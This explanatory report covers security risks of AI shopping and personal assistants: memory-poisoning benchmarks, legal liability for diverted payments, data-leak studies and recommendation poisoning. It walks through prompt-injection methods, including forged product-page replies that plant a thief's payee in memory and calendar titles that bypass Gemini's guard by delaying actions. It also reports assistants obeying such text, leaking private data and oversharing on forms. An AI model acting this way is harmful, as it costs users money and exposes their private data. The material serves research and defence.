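A single attack can divert several payments if the assistant writes the thief's details into its own notes. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of such attacks. Its main tests used Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant that loads a memory file at the start of every session.

In one case, the user asked the assistant to buy office equipment. The product page for a monitor ended with a forged customer question and a reply, supposedly from the shop, that its payment arrangements had changed. The reply included a request that the assistant save a new payee for all future orders, and the assistant, running on the model Qwen3-235B, did so. In a fresh session, the user asked for the cheapest accessory in the catalogue. The assistant ordered a keyboard for 399 yuan and directed the payment to the attacker,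 without reopening the monitor's page.

GPT-5.4 read the same forged reply but didn't save it. It used the shop's official payment instructions, which it had found on another product's page. This defence depended on the correct details appearing in a place the model gave more weight than a customer question.

The benchmark has 101 attacks across 12 everyday tasks, and 36 of them work through memory. The researchers planted the text once and ran five later sessions. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the average number of those sessions in which an attack did its harm.

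| Model | Same-session attacks that succeeded | Memory attacks saved | Memory attacks that later caused harm | Harmful sessions per memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 8% | 8% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 22% | 22% | 0.9 |
| GLM-5 | 34% | 25% | 11% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 47% | 39% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 67% | 53% | 2.2 |

Memory attacks were less likely to work than same-session attacks, but they could cause more harm in total because one attack could affect several sessions. Same-session attacks on Qwen3 succeeded 57% of the time, and each could succeed only once, while a memory attack harmed the user in an average of 2.2 of the five later sessions. Harm was about as common in the fifth session as in the first. In a further test on three of the models, assistants with explicit permission to delete suspicious notes from memory never deleted one in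 the later sessions.

Some features of the test raise these figures. Nanobot's memory file opens with an instruction to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation, so a model that followed a planted note was also following its provider's instructions. The later request never varied and was always on a relevant topic, so Xu and colleagues accept that the memory results are an upper bound. On Hermes, another open-source assistant, memory attacks succeeded 28% of the time against Qwen3 and 6% against Claude, compared with 53% and 22% on Nanobot. Only seven of the 36 memory attacks involve shopping or bank transfers, and all the assistant's tools were simulated, so no bank could question a payment.

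AP2 would probably have stopped the keyboard payment. The genuine shop would have signed a checkout naming itself as the payee, and an order that sent the money elsewhere would not have matched. A thief could respond by saving a different note that recommends buying office equipment from a shop the thief owns. The thief's shop would then sign its own checkout, and every check would pass.

### An imagined gift-card theft

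Palo Alto Networks' *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* presents a hypothetical scenario in which a thief profits even from an order at an honest shop. The company's staff devised the scenario with help from language models, and the paper reports no test of it.

In the scenario, an assistant looks for coupons on a discount website. Hidden text on the site makes it add a $100 digital gift card to the user's cart, with the thief's email address as the recipient. The approval screen shows only the total, and the assistant might explain the increase as taxes and fees. The user approves the purchase, and the shop emails the card to the thief.

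The thief doesn't need to change the payee, because the money goes to the shop the user chose. The shop signs a cart that contains a gift card, and the mandates match that cart, so whether the theft succeeds depends on the approval screen. Palo Alto Networks accepts that the theft requires a badly designed screen, and AP2's trusted surface is supposed to obtain informed consent. A screen that listed every item, its recipient and its delivery address would expose the theft to anyone who read it, though people missed most of the sneaked-in extras in Cuvin and colleagues' experiment.

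Real evidence of diverted payments is still thin. The nearest case is the fake software site that asked assistants for $3.

### Whether a diverted $200 payment counts as authorised

If a thief does get $200 through an assistant, the refund depends mainly on whether the law regards the user as having authorised the payment. The same theft can happen in three ways:

- The user sees an unfamiliar shop, a coat and a total of $200, and approves the payment with a fingerprint. The shop is fake.
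- The user has allowed the assistant to buy a coat for up to $200. While the user is away, planted text sends it to the fake shop.
- The user has allowed purchases only from two named shops, but the assistant sends $200 to somebody else.

The fingerprint makes the first payment look authorised, even though a fraudster deceived the user. The payment outside the limits looks unauthorised. The purchase made in the user's absence is the hardest to classify, because the assistant had permission to spend the money but not to pay a fraudster.

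In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its Regulation E cover debit cards and electronic bank transfers. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group for retail banks, explains how these rules might apply to assistants. Section 1005.6 of Regulation E limits a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers to $50 if the customer reports them within two days, and to $500 if the customer reports them later but within 60 days. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

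However, section 1005.2(m) excludes transfers by someone to whom the customer gave a card or login, even if that person went beyond what the customer allowed. The exclusion ends once the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It also doesn't apply to someone who obtained the card or login by fraud or robbery.

A bank could argue that the user willingly gave the assistant access and must accept its mistakes, just as they would if they had lent their card to a relative. The user could reply that a thief took control of the assistant by fraud and that they never gave the thief access. Both arguments are plausible. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on payments by assistants as of January 2026.

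Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, raises the same problem in different words. Section 1026.12(b) limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as authorised if the person had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". In *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a Connecticut case from 2001, a man received $25 a month for letting somebody else use his card account. The court held that he couldn't call a disputed charge unauthorised, even though the other user might not have made it. The comparison is imperfect because an assistant's user pays for the service instead of earning from it, but the case shows that a cardholder can lose this protection by sharing access.

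### Refunds by card and by bank transfer

A credit card holder may not have to prove that the payment was unauthorised. If the fake shop never sends the coat, section 1026.13 of Regulation Z lets the customer dispute the charge as a billing error, whoever authorised it. The major card networks also promise cardholders no liability for unauthorised payments and offer further chargeback rights, which reverse a payment at the shop's expense. A bank transfer to the same thief has no comparable protection once it counts as authorised.

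Under British and EU law, who bears the loss also depends on whether the user consented to the payment. Under regulations 76 and 77 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and an honest customer who was not grossly negligent loses at most £35. Articles 73 and 74 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive impose a similar duty and limit the customer's loss to €50. Neither law specifies whether a payment made by a deceived assistant has the user's consent.

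The UK protects people who authorise a payment more than the US or the EU does. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card company jointly liable with the seller for many purchases of more than £100, and our user's $200 is roughly £150. For bank transfers within the UK, Payment Systems Regulator rules have required banks since October 2024 to refund most scam victims, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the refund equally and may deduct up to £100 from it. A bank that applied the full deduction would refund only about £50 of the £150.

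| How the user paid | If the payment counts as unauthorised | If it counts as authorised |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | User loses at most $50, usually nothing | Dispute possible if the goods never arrive |
| US debit card | User loses at most $50 if they report it within two days, usually nothing | Chargeback possible |
| US bank transfer | User loses at most $50 if they report it within two days | Usually no refund |
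| UK credit card | User loses at most £35 | Section 75 claim or chargeback possible |
| UK bank transfer | User loses at most £35 | Scam refund possible, less up to £100 |
| EU card | User loses at most €50 | Chargeback possible |
| EU bank transfer | User loses at most €50 | No general right to a refund |

The British scam rules cover customers whom a fraudster has deceived into making a payment. It isn't clear that they apply if the fraudster deceived only the assistant, so a fully automatic purchase could end up with less protection than one the user approved by mistake. The UK Treasury may provide further guidance in its response to a consultation that covers payments by AI agents. According to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, that response was due in the last quarter of 2026, and policy statements from the Financial Conduct Authority were expected in 2027 or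 2028.

An assistant can also change the user's rights by choosing how to pay. A thief who would lose a card dispute has a reason to ask for a bank transfer or cryptocurrency, and the Consumer Bankers Association notes that US refund law may not cover some or all cryptocurrency payments. A setting that allows only credit cards would therefore make it harder for the thief to keep the money and easier for the user to recover it.

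### What the assistant's provider owes the user

The provider's terms of service may promise more than the law requires, but users have little power to negotiate them. The bankers, merchants, technology companies and consumer advocates at the symposium behind the Consumer Bankers Association's paper did not expect contracts to give users significant protection. A user could also sue the provider for negligence or over a defective product, but the participants doubted that many people would do so over small losses, partly because most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. A user who lost $200 could pay more than that for one hour with a lawyer.

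American contract law could make things worse for users, who may owe a shop for an order they never saw. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed what they did. An honest shop that received a properly signed order also has a fair claim to the money, since it had no way to know that text on another website had misled the assistant.

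Mandates help settle such disputes, but they don't necessarily help the user. Under version 0.1 of AP2, merchants may submit them as evidence when a customer disputes a charge. A mandate proves the user's case if the assistant broke a clearly stated limit, but it supports whoever wants to keep the money if the user approved the fake shop's checkout. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises people to keep their original instructions, spending limits and approvals. The instructions matter most because they may show how what the user signed differs from what they asked for.

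In April 2026 American Express announced that it would cover some of these losses, those caused by AI agents' errors, and called this an industry first. Under the conditions in its *The next generation of commerce*, the protection will apply "in the future" to the company's US credit cards. The agent must be registered with American Express and must send it a purchase intent that the cardholder has confirmed. If the purchase deviates from that intent, the cardholder first tries to return it, and American Express then covers the full amount and other reasonable charges.

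This would probably cover the $200 that went to a payee outside the two named shops. It might not cover a coat from the fake shop if the recorded intent was only "a coat, up to $200", because the purchase fits those words. It may also exclude subjective requests, such as one for the "best" item. American Express can't reasonably insure against differences in taste, but this exclusion would leave out most of the steering described earlier, where a user asked for a good coat and got a slightly worse one. A cardholder in this position still has the ordinary right to dispute a charge.

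### What six banks want changed

On 22 September 2026, six banks (NatWest, ING, Capital One, Bank of America, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) warned that assistants could increase fraud, scams and privacy breaches. They said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Their examples include agents that ask for card details and type them directly into websites, and agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker safeguards.

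PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the banks also complained that liability is unclear and that "disputes processes do not involve all relevant parties". A card dispute normally involves the customer, the shop and their banks. The assistant's provider has the record of which page changed the order, but it has no established role in the process. Unless it shares that record, the other parties have to argue about an event that none of them saw.

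The banks plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure when an AI agent takes part in a transaction, more transparency about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customer data. Disclosure would at least let a bank apply different fraud checks to payments by assistants. The banks have a financial interest in these proposals. They refund many fraud victims and would like other companies to share the cost, and they could lose card fees if assistants moved payments elsewhere. Their warning is good evidence of what worries banks, but neither news report about it includes a count of diverted payments.

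### How the allocation of losses changes spending on security

A company that bears a loss has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a provider's assistants make 10 million payments a year, and thieves divert one in 1,000 of them at $200 each. The annual loss is $2 million. A safeguard that costs $600,000 a year would prevent half of that loss, or $1 million.

| Provider's share of the losses | What the safeguard saves the provider | Worth $600,000 to the provider? |
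|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 50% | $500,000 | No |
| 0% | Nothing, apart from its reputation | Only if enough users would otherwise leave |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem with splitting losses. If the provider and the banks each bear half, neither will pay for the safeguard alone, although together they would gain $400,000 a year from it. They would have to agree to share the cost. The same problem arises with any safeguard that one company pays for and another benefits from.

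Who should pay also depends on what each party can do to prevent the theft. A provider can train its model to ignore planted instructions, protect the memory file and keep payee details out of reach of web pages. A marketplace can remove forged reviews. The thief's bank can refuse to open an account for a shop that doesn't exist, and the user's bank can question a large payment to a new recipient. Users can set limits and read the approval screen, but they can't inspect the model or the pages it read.

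If users bear the loss, providers have a weaker reason to spend on security, and cautious people will not let assistants pay. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, only 24% of consumers were willing to let an AI agent both shop and pay. If shops bear the loss, they may block outside assistants, as Amazon and some airlines already do for various reasons. If banks bear it, they will probably decline more payments from assistants, including legitimate ones, because they can see a strange payee but not the planted text that misled the assistant.

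The argument for making providers pay is strongest for attacks on the model itself. The provider chose the model, can correct it for every user at once and holds the records needed to find the cause. It can also spread the cost over all its users. A charge of 20 cents on each of the 10 million payments would cover the $2 million in losses, while a user who bears the loss alone would lose $200. Liability would also make the provider consider expected losses before letting the assistant buy without the user's approval, a feature it might otherwise launch early to attract customers.

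But full compensation could make users careless about approvals, since somebody else would pay for their mistakes. It would also attract false claims. Palo Alto Networks notes that shops already lose a great deal to customers who dispute legitimate purchases, and "my assistant did it" would be an easy excuse that is hard to disprove. Providers could respond by allowing purchases only from large, well-known shops, which would protect users but hurt small sellers. An open-source assistant run at home may have no provider able to pay.

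Sharing one model also makes these losses harder to insure, because a single attack can affect many users at once. Car accidents mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict next year's total fairly well. But one planted text that works on a popular assistant could divert 50,000 payments in an afternoon. At $200 each, the loss would be $10 million, five times the annual loss in the example. A small provider might go bankrupt just when its users needed refunds, so it would need reserves or insurance before they could rely on its promise to pay.

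A provider also shouldn't have to pay for every bad purchase. If a fake shop would have fooled a careful person as easily as the assistant, the bank that gave the shop an account is more at fault, and existing card rules already pass much of that cost to the shop's side. It makes most sense to hold the provider liable when the assistant exceeded a signed limit or changed an order because of planted text. A small deduction from each refund, as in the British scam rules, would give users some reason to keep reading approval screens.

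Even this narrower liability gives the provider a reason to keep the user's signed instructions vague, since it pays only for purchases outside them and its assistant helps to write them. An instruction to buy "a coat, up to $200, from any seller" exposes the provider to far fewer claims than one that specifies a particular model from one of two named shops. A rule could remove much of this advantage by resolving any ambiguity in the provider's wording in the user's favour, as courts often do with insurance policies.

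The burden of proof could matter as much as the liability rule. The user may know only that a coat never arrived, and the forged review that misled the assistant may have vanished by the time anyone investigates. Regulation E requires a bank to prove that its customer authorised a transfer, largely because the bank keeps the records. When an assistant makes the payment, its provider keeps the most useful records. If the provider had to show that no planted text changed the order, it would have a reason to store every page the assistant read before paying. That archive would also contain much private information about users.

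## Testing whether private data can be drawn out

Leakage happens when an assistant discloses private data to someone who should not have it. A bank can sometimes reverse a diverted payment, but no one can undo the leak of an email. The victim may also never find out, because the original email is still in the inbox and there is no equivalent of a bank statement to show that someone else has a copy.

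### What an assistant holds and who wants it

A shopping assistant needs a delivery address, a way to pay and some idea of the user's budget. It can reach far more once the user connects other accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email, 33% to their web browsers, 29% to their cloud storage, 27% to their calendars and 20% to their financial accounts.

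| Data | Who might want it | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Thieves, blackmailers, business rivals | Other accounts, through password resets; secrets to threaten the user with |
| Calendar | Burglars, a jealous partner, a boss | When the home is empty, where the user will be and whom they are meeting |
| Home address and phone number | Stalkers, scammers, marketers | A way to reach the user |
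| Card details | Thieves | Goods or cash, until the bank blocks the card |
| Purchase history | Advertisers, rival shops, scammers | Better-aimed adverts, or a fake delivery message that names a real order |
| Budget | Sellers | Part of the difference between the usual price and the user's limit |

Providers can make some of this data less valuable to a thief by using substitute card numbers, as ChatGPT Wallet does, or by having the assistant ignore password-reset links in a mailbox, as Muse does.

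A user's budget is unusual private data because an ordinary shop can profit from knowing it without committing fraud. Suppose a user allows the assistant to spend up to $120 on a coat that a shop normally sells for $90. If the assistant reveals the limit, the shop can quote $120 and earn $30 more.

A seller who doesn't know the most each customer would pay has to guess. Say a coat costs the shop $60, and three customers would pay at most $90, $105 and $120. At a price of $90, all three buy it and the shop makes a profit of $90. At $105 it sells two coats and makes $90 again, and at $120 it sells one and makes $60. A shop that knew all three limits could charge each customer their limit and make $135, which is 50% more than it could make with a single price.

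A shop that shows everybody the same price can still use a buyer's spending limit, for example by withholding a discount code. This fails if the assistant finds the coat for $90 elsewhere, so knowing the budget probably helps most when selling things that are hard to compare, such as building work. The assistant can also reveal the limit without being attacked, by typing "coat under $120" into the shop's search box. People do this too, but an assistant could easily search without the limit and filter out the expensive coats itself.

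### When a disclosure is wrong

An assistant that shops for its user has to share some private data, such as the address a shop needs to deliver a coat, so a rule against all sharing would keep it from doing its job. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a better test. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways that are appropriate to the setting. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which the recipient gets it.

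Giving the coat shop the user's address for delivery passes this test, but giving it to a stranger who wrote a review does not, even though the user's neighbours all know it. A user who returns a coat because an illness made her lose weight has to tell the shop that it doesn't fit, but not why.

An assistant can fail this test in two ways. In theft by injected instruction, an outsider's text gives the assistant a new aim, such as sending bank statements to a stranger. In oversharing, the assistant still pursues the user's aim but misjudges what the recipient needs, for example by telling a shop about the user's illness. A filter that looks for planted commands may stop the theft, but it won't catch oversharing because no command was planted.

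The theory is harder to apply where people have not yet agreed on what is normal. Shoppers often tell a salesperson roughly what they want to spend, but someone who hired a negotiator would be angry if the negotiator told the seller their limit. An assistant does both jobs, so its provider has to decide which standard applies.

### Three conditions for theft

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and has a way to send data out.

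OpenAI's example of the stolen bank statements shows why removing any one of these blocks the route:

- If the assistant can't open the statements, it may obey the stranger's email but has nothing to send.
- If it never reads text from outsiders, the stranger can't give it instructions.
- If it can't send anything out, it may find the statements, but the stranger never receives them.

A way to send data out is the easiest of the three conditions to overlook. An assistant that can't send email may still be able to open web pages, and a web address can contain stolen text, which the owner of the website can then read. Willison notes that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can also carry data out. Email can supply all three conditions at once, because an email account holds private data, accepts messages from strangers and can usually send messages.

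A shopping assistant can't permanently give up any of the three, since it needs the address, has to read sellers' pages and must submit an order. It can give them up for particular tasks, for instance by having no access to email while it reads product pages. But memory shared between tasks can undo this separation. If an assistant saves an attacker's instruction while shopping, it may follow that instruction the next day, when it has access to email. In Xu and colleagues' tests, assistants similarly saved a payee from a forged reply and used it later. Later sections cover designs that separate trusted from untrusted text.

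Breaking the trifecta also doesn't prevent oversharing, because the shop receives the extra information through the order form, which the user wanted the assistant to fill in.

### Attacks through calendar invitations

The best-known demonstration on a widely used product targeted Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attacks that arrive through calendar invitations, emails or shared documents. Most require only a laptop and the victim's email address. Strict calendar settings can keep out invitations from strangers, but may still let in those from a colleague, partner or former friend.

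In the calendar attacks, the researchers hid instructions in the title of an invitation. Gemini read them only when the user asked about upcoming events. Google had tried to prevent one part of the assistant from triggering another within a single request. The researchers got around this by instructing Gemini to wait for the user's next message, such as a thank-you, before acting.

One attack opened a web address containing the titles of six of the user's meetings, so the titles appeared in the records of a website the researchers controlled. Another leaked the subject of an email. Others revealed the user's approximate location, started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or opened the windows of a flat with connected appliances. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android. The researchers tested all the attacks on their own accounts.

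They rated each attack by combining its likely harm with how easy it is to carry out:

| Rating | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Critical | Stealing emails, streaming video of the user, opening windows, spreading from one mailbox to the next |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Finding the user's location, abusive messages, switching on the boiler or the lights |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
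| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the 14 attacks, or 71%, are rated high or worse, although the paper gives the figure as 73%. These ratings don't measure how often an attack works, and Nassi and colleagues report no success rates over repeated runs. The "likelihood" score averages six factors, such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs, but it doesn't estimate how many people would want to try.

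The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google replied that it had sped up work on its defences. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious web addresses and better detection of planted instructions. It said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to check that these defences worked. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

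Nassi and colleagues estimate that a full set of defences would lower every rating to medium or below, but they did not repeat their attacks on the defended system to check. The new likelihood score is about 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for "moderately likely", which would raise the most harmful attacks from medium to high. The score assumes that an attacker would need months to prepare. If a few weeks were enough, it would rise to 1.33.

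### Stealing what an assistant sees during a task

A bank's assistant may see a customer's balance, address and password while doing a routine task. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this data a planted instruction could extract. They built a fictitious banking assistant, ran it on six models, and tried four planted instructions on each of 16 banking tasks. All four instructions told the assistant to email the customer's details to the attacker, but they differed in whether they mentioned a password.

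On average, most models leaked something in about 20% of runs and Llama-4 did so in 40%, but the rates varied widely by request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the data in 93% of runs when the password was not among the items requested. When asked only for the password, every model except Llama-4 refused every time.

Asking for the password along with other data worked better than asking for it alone. When the attacker also asked for one other detail, GPT-3.5 disclosed the password in three of the 16 tasks and Llama-4 in two. With two other details, every model except GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 disclosed it at least occasionally. Safety training had probably made the models more cautious about the word "password" than about a home address, although the address is much more useful to an attacker who wants to locate somebody.

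Alizadeh and colleagues then tested defences on GPT-4o. On the original tasks, a detector for planted instructions cut the leak rate to zero, and so did having the software repeat the user's request after each step. They then added 32 tasks, covering more than 30 types of personal data. Without defences, GPT-4o leaked in about 15% of runs on the larger set, and no defence stopped every leak. Repeating the request became much less effective. The detector still kept leaks close to zero, but the assistant completed far fewer tasks with it.

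Another defence, which also kept leaks close to zero, allowed the assistant only the tools it needed for the current task. This often leaves no way to send private data to an attacker, because an assistant that is checking a balance doesn't need to send email. The defence can't help when the user's own task involves sending email.

All six models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants. But a test that asks only for passwords is probably still inadequate, since it would have made five of the six models look perfectly safe.

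### Oversharing with no attacker

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant reveals private data when nobody is attacking it. The benchmark has 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. For each task, the assistant gets a long chat, email thread or set of notes containing the information it needs, plus private facts unrelated to the task. In one example, the user asks for a short comment approving a colleague's code, and the assistant publicly mentions that another colleague will soon be away.

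The benchmark applies a rule called data minimisation, which is stricter than contextual integrity and allows the assistant to use sensitive information only if the task requires it. Another model, GPT-4o, checked everything the assistant typed for sensitive information the task did not require.

| Model | Tasks with a leak | With privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 9% |
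| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 12% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% |

The privacy instructions listed kinds of sensitive data and included worked examples. They lowered the share of completed tasks by only about two to six percentage points. Most of the reduction in leaks came from forum posts. Before the instructions were added, at least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a post, compared with 18 afterwards. On the shop's contact form, the number only fell from 22 to 16 of 42 tasks. Adding a product to a wish list caused a leak in one of 26 tasks with or without the instructions, presumably because the assistant hardly had to write anything.

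Asking a model whether it would share each fact is an unreliable test of whether it leaks private data, and the error can go either way. GPT-4o mini approved of sharing in only 11% of cases but leaked in 46% of tasks. Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that asking makes models look more private than they are, but the figures they compare the answers with are identical to the models' task-completion scores. Compared with the models' actual privacy scores, the answers made the two Llama models look less private than they were in practice.

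### When a shop designs the form

A shop can exploit oversharing once it notices that assistants fill in whatever fields it shows them. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on four kinds of form, including a product return. For the return, the shop's page had optional fields and visible text suggesting that more information would help the shop process it, but no planted commands. The assistant could also open the user's account pages, which held data the return didn't require.

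Each completed return received a score from 0 to 100, based on how many kinds of private data the assistant disclosed and how sensitive they were. With a plain form, all six models scored close to zero. With the suggestive text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9, GPT-5.4 scored 85.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24.0. These three also disclosed information about other people, such as members of the user's household.

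The other three models stayed at zero, but they completed only six, two and one of their ten returns, so this is weak evidence that they are careful. Much of the difference between models may again come from competence.

The problem can get worse when the user leaves out something the form requires, such as an order number, because the assistant may search the account for it and pick up other private data on the way. In the return task, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0 to 58.1 when the user's summary lacked a required detail. In a job application, by contrast, three models made up an email address instead of looking for the real one, which protected the user's privacy but ruined the application.

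Strict instructions about which data to use helped, but sometimes stopped the assistant from completing the task. On the travel form, they lowered the average score from 34.9 to 8.8, but also cut completed bookings from 50% to about 32%. A check just before submission worked better. A separate model compared each field with what the user had provided and cleared any optional field that contained more than that. Across the three models tested, this lowered the average score from 32.4 to 1.2 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

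But the check always let required fields through, so a shop that wanted the data could make the field required. The assistant would then have to ask the user or give up on the form.

Cheong and colleagues doubt that user approval would help much, because the assistant has already read the private data and filled in the form by the time the user sees it. As with payments, approval can still prevent the disclosure if the screen shows every field and the user reads them.

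### Leaks in products people use

*ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw that let an attacker extract a ChatGPT user's email. ChatGPT runs code in sealed-off compartments with no direct access to the internet. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, compartments belonging to different customers could nevertheless reach the same internal store of software packages, attach notes to items in it, and read each other's notes.

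The attacker first had to get the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to check the store. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT found a hidden task there, fetched data from the victim's Gmail account and left it in the store for the attacker. It answered the victim's visible question as usual. According to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*, the only sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" notice.

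OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had taken the store out of use, which closed the route by which data could leave. Willison says providers usually fix such leaks this way. The leak was possible even though OpenAI had deliberately kept the compartments off the internet, which shows how hard it is to list every route in advance. Check Point demonstrated the leak with its own test, so this is evidence of a real weakness, not of stolen customer data.

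Other assistants had similar trouble that year. Manus, a general-purpose AI agent, detected a plainly worded command in an email and warned its user. But TechRadar reports that when researchers at Salt Labs disguised harmless test code in an email, Manus ran the code before warning the user. The flaw has since been fixed. A late warning can help a user cancel a payment, but it can't undo a data leak. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three related ways to take data from Microsoft's assistant without the victim clicking on anything.

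### Testing with planted false data

A tester can look for leaks by inventing a user and giving each private fact a distinctive false value. The inbox might mention a street that doesn't exist, the calendar a meeting with an invented name, and the account page a made-up order number. If the street name turns up in a shop's form, the tester knows that the assistant leaked data from the inbox. Because the data is false, no real person is harmed if the attack works.

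As in the purchase tests, runs on an honest page provide the baseline, here the rate at which the assistant overshares without an attack. The tester should search everything the assistant sends, including search queries, web addresses, form fields and messages, for private data. The tester should also decide beforehand which facts each recipient needs, because otherwise the delivery address would count as a leak in every purchase.

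Searching for exact words misses many leaks. An assistant might tell a shop that its user "is recovering from an operation" without copying a word from the medical letter, so Zharmagambetov and colleagues used a model as the judge. Cheong and colleagues relied on keywords, but compared the results with human judgements in 200 runs and found close agreement. An attacker can also have the assistant encode the data or split it into pieces, which might defeat both methods.

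The search also covers only the channels the tester watches. Someone checking ChatGPT's emails and web requests would have missed the data passing through the internal store. And a test that ends with the session can't show what the assistant saved in memory and might disclose later, or what an honest-looking shop does with the data afterwards.

Data that is obviously fake can also distort the result. If the inbox belongs to "Test User" of 1 Example Street, the model may recognise a test and behave more carefully, or treat the data as worthless and share it freely. The inbox should look like an ordinary person's, with the few planted facts scattered among years of routine email.

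An assistant may leak its user's budget without stating it in any message. To detect this, the tester can send the same assistant to the same shop for a coat that normally costs $90, with spending limits of $95, $120 and $150, many times each and in random order. If the shop's quotes rise with the limit, the shop is learning something about the limit. The tester also has to check that the quotes are for the same coat, since a larger budget may lead the assistant to choose a better one.

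## Testing whether recommendations serve someone other than the user

An outsider can profit from changing what an assistant recommends even if the assistant never buys anything. A user may ask which savings account to open, which plumber to call or whether a news story is true, and then act on the answer alone. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that more than half of the 4,189 British adults surveyed by the consumer organisation Which? in September 2025 use AI to search the web.

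A search engine shows a page of links, so a user who distrusts the top result can try the sixth. An assistant may name only one option. If 1,000 people ask it for a budgeting app and it always gives the same name, the makers of the other apps get nothing from those users. The users also can't see what the assistant left out. They can check a false statement about an app, but they have no reason to look for an app they have never heard of.

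To find out whom a recommendation serves, a tester has to know what the assistant would have said without the suspected influence. That influence can come from an outsider or from the assistant's provider.

### Pages written for chatbots to quote

The simplest method is to publish a page that answers a question users are likely to ask, and wait for the assistant's search to find it. A BBC journalist used it to make ChatGPT tell other people that he was a champion hot-dog eater, a claim he had made up. He needed only one blog post, according to Futurism. The marketing agency Fractl invented a company, and AI models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), though the average rate was probably lower.

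The false claims about the journalist's hot-dog career and the invented company were easy to plant because presumably nobody else had written about either and the assistant found nothing to contradict them. Similarly, Zscaler's fake DeBank site fooled no model that could also see the real one. Sellers should therefore find it much easier to get an assistant to recommend them as "the best accountant for dentists in Leeds" than to get it to name their shoe the best for running.

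Chatbots also make mistakes when no one has planted false information. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes how the company, which sells search marketing tools, invented a brand called Xarumei and asked eight AI products about it. Some questions assumed events that had never happened, such as a surge in Black Friday sales. In the first phase, two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly, while Perplexity failed about 40%, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. A tester who found such errors after a rival had published misleading claims might wrongly blame the rival for them.

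An outsider can post reviews on someone else's website instead of building one. In StakeBench, planted reviews often changed what assistants bought. They could presumably also influence recommendations for a restaurant or a dentist, where no checkout record would show what the user chose.

### Instructions to remember a brand

A company can also try to influence every later answer by getting its name into the assistant's memory. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026) calls this recommendation poisoning. A website offers a button for summarizing the page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which includes both a request for the summary and a request to remember the company as a trusted source.

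Models are trained to discount commands in outside text, but this command arrives in the box where the user normally types, so the assistant has little to distinguish it from one the user wrote. The user could read the whole request, though somebody who has just clicked a button for a summary probably won't.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. The requests came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Website owners can easily add such buttons with free software, which its makers advertise as a "growth hack".

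Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. So the 50 requests show that companies are trying this, but not that anyone received a worse recommendation. The count could also be far too low, because the researchers looked at links in emails and would have missed any button whose link was never emailed.

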